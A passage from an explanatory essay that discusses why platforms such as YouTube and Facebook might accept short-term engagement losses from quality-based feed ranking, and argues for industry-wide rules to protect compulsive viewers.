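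Smaller changes may reduce engagement only slightly, or even increase it over time. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but it had recovered after three months and later exceeded that of a comparison group. At Facebook, people whose feeds were ranked using fewer quality measures were more active after a month but less active after two years. Stray and colleagues also found that rankings could reduce political hostility without reducing engagement.

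Companies may miss such gains because their tests are too short. Experiments used to decide whether to launch a feature typically last one or two weeks, and YouTube's change would have looked like a failure at that point. The economist Cunningham adds in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement. Such teams have little reason to accept a loss now for a gain next year.

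Companies may also have another commercial reason for restraint. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user whose session is as long as possible gets no benefit from it and is about to quit, so a slightly better alternative could draw them away. But this incentive protects only people who are able to leave, because a company could keep making money from someone who watches compulsively and always comes back.

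Protecting those people would involve a real loss. In the three-video example, showing the recovery story instead of the monologue cuts predicted watch time from 1.0 to 0.6, or by 40 percent. If a platform made such swaps for a tenth of the viewing of a tenth of its users, and those users watched as much as everyone else, total watch time would fall by:

$$0.10 \times 0.10 \times 0.40 = 0.004$$

A loss of 0.4 percent is more than five times the 0.071 percent that Kuaishou's engineers gained from the change described in *AgentX*. A company that accepted such a loss alone would also risk losing viewers to its rivals. Rules for all large platforms would remove much of that disadvantage, and could require them to protect the few users most at risk without taking personalised feeds away from everyone.
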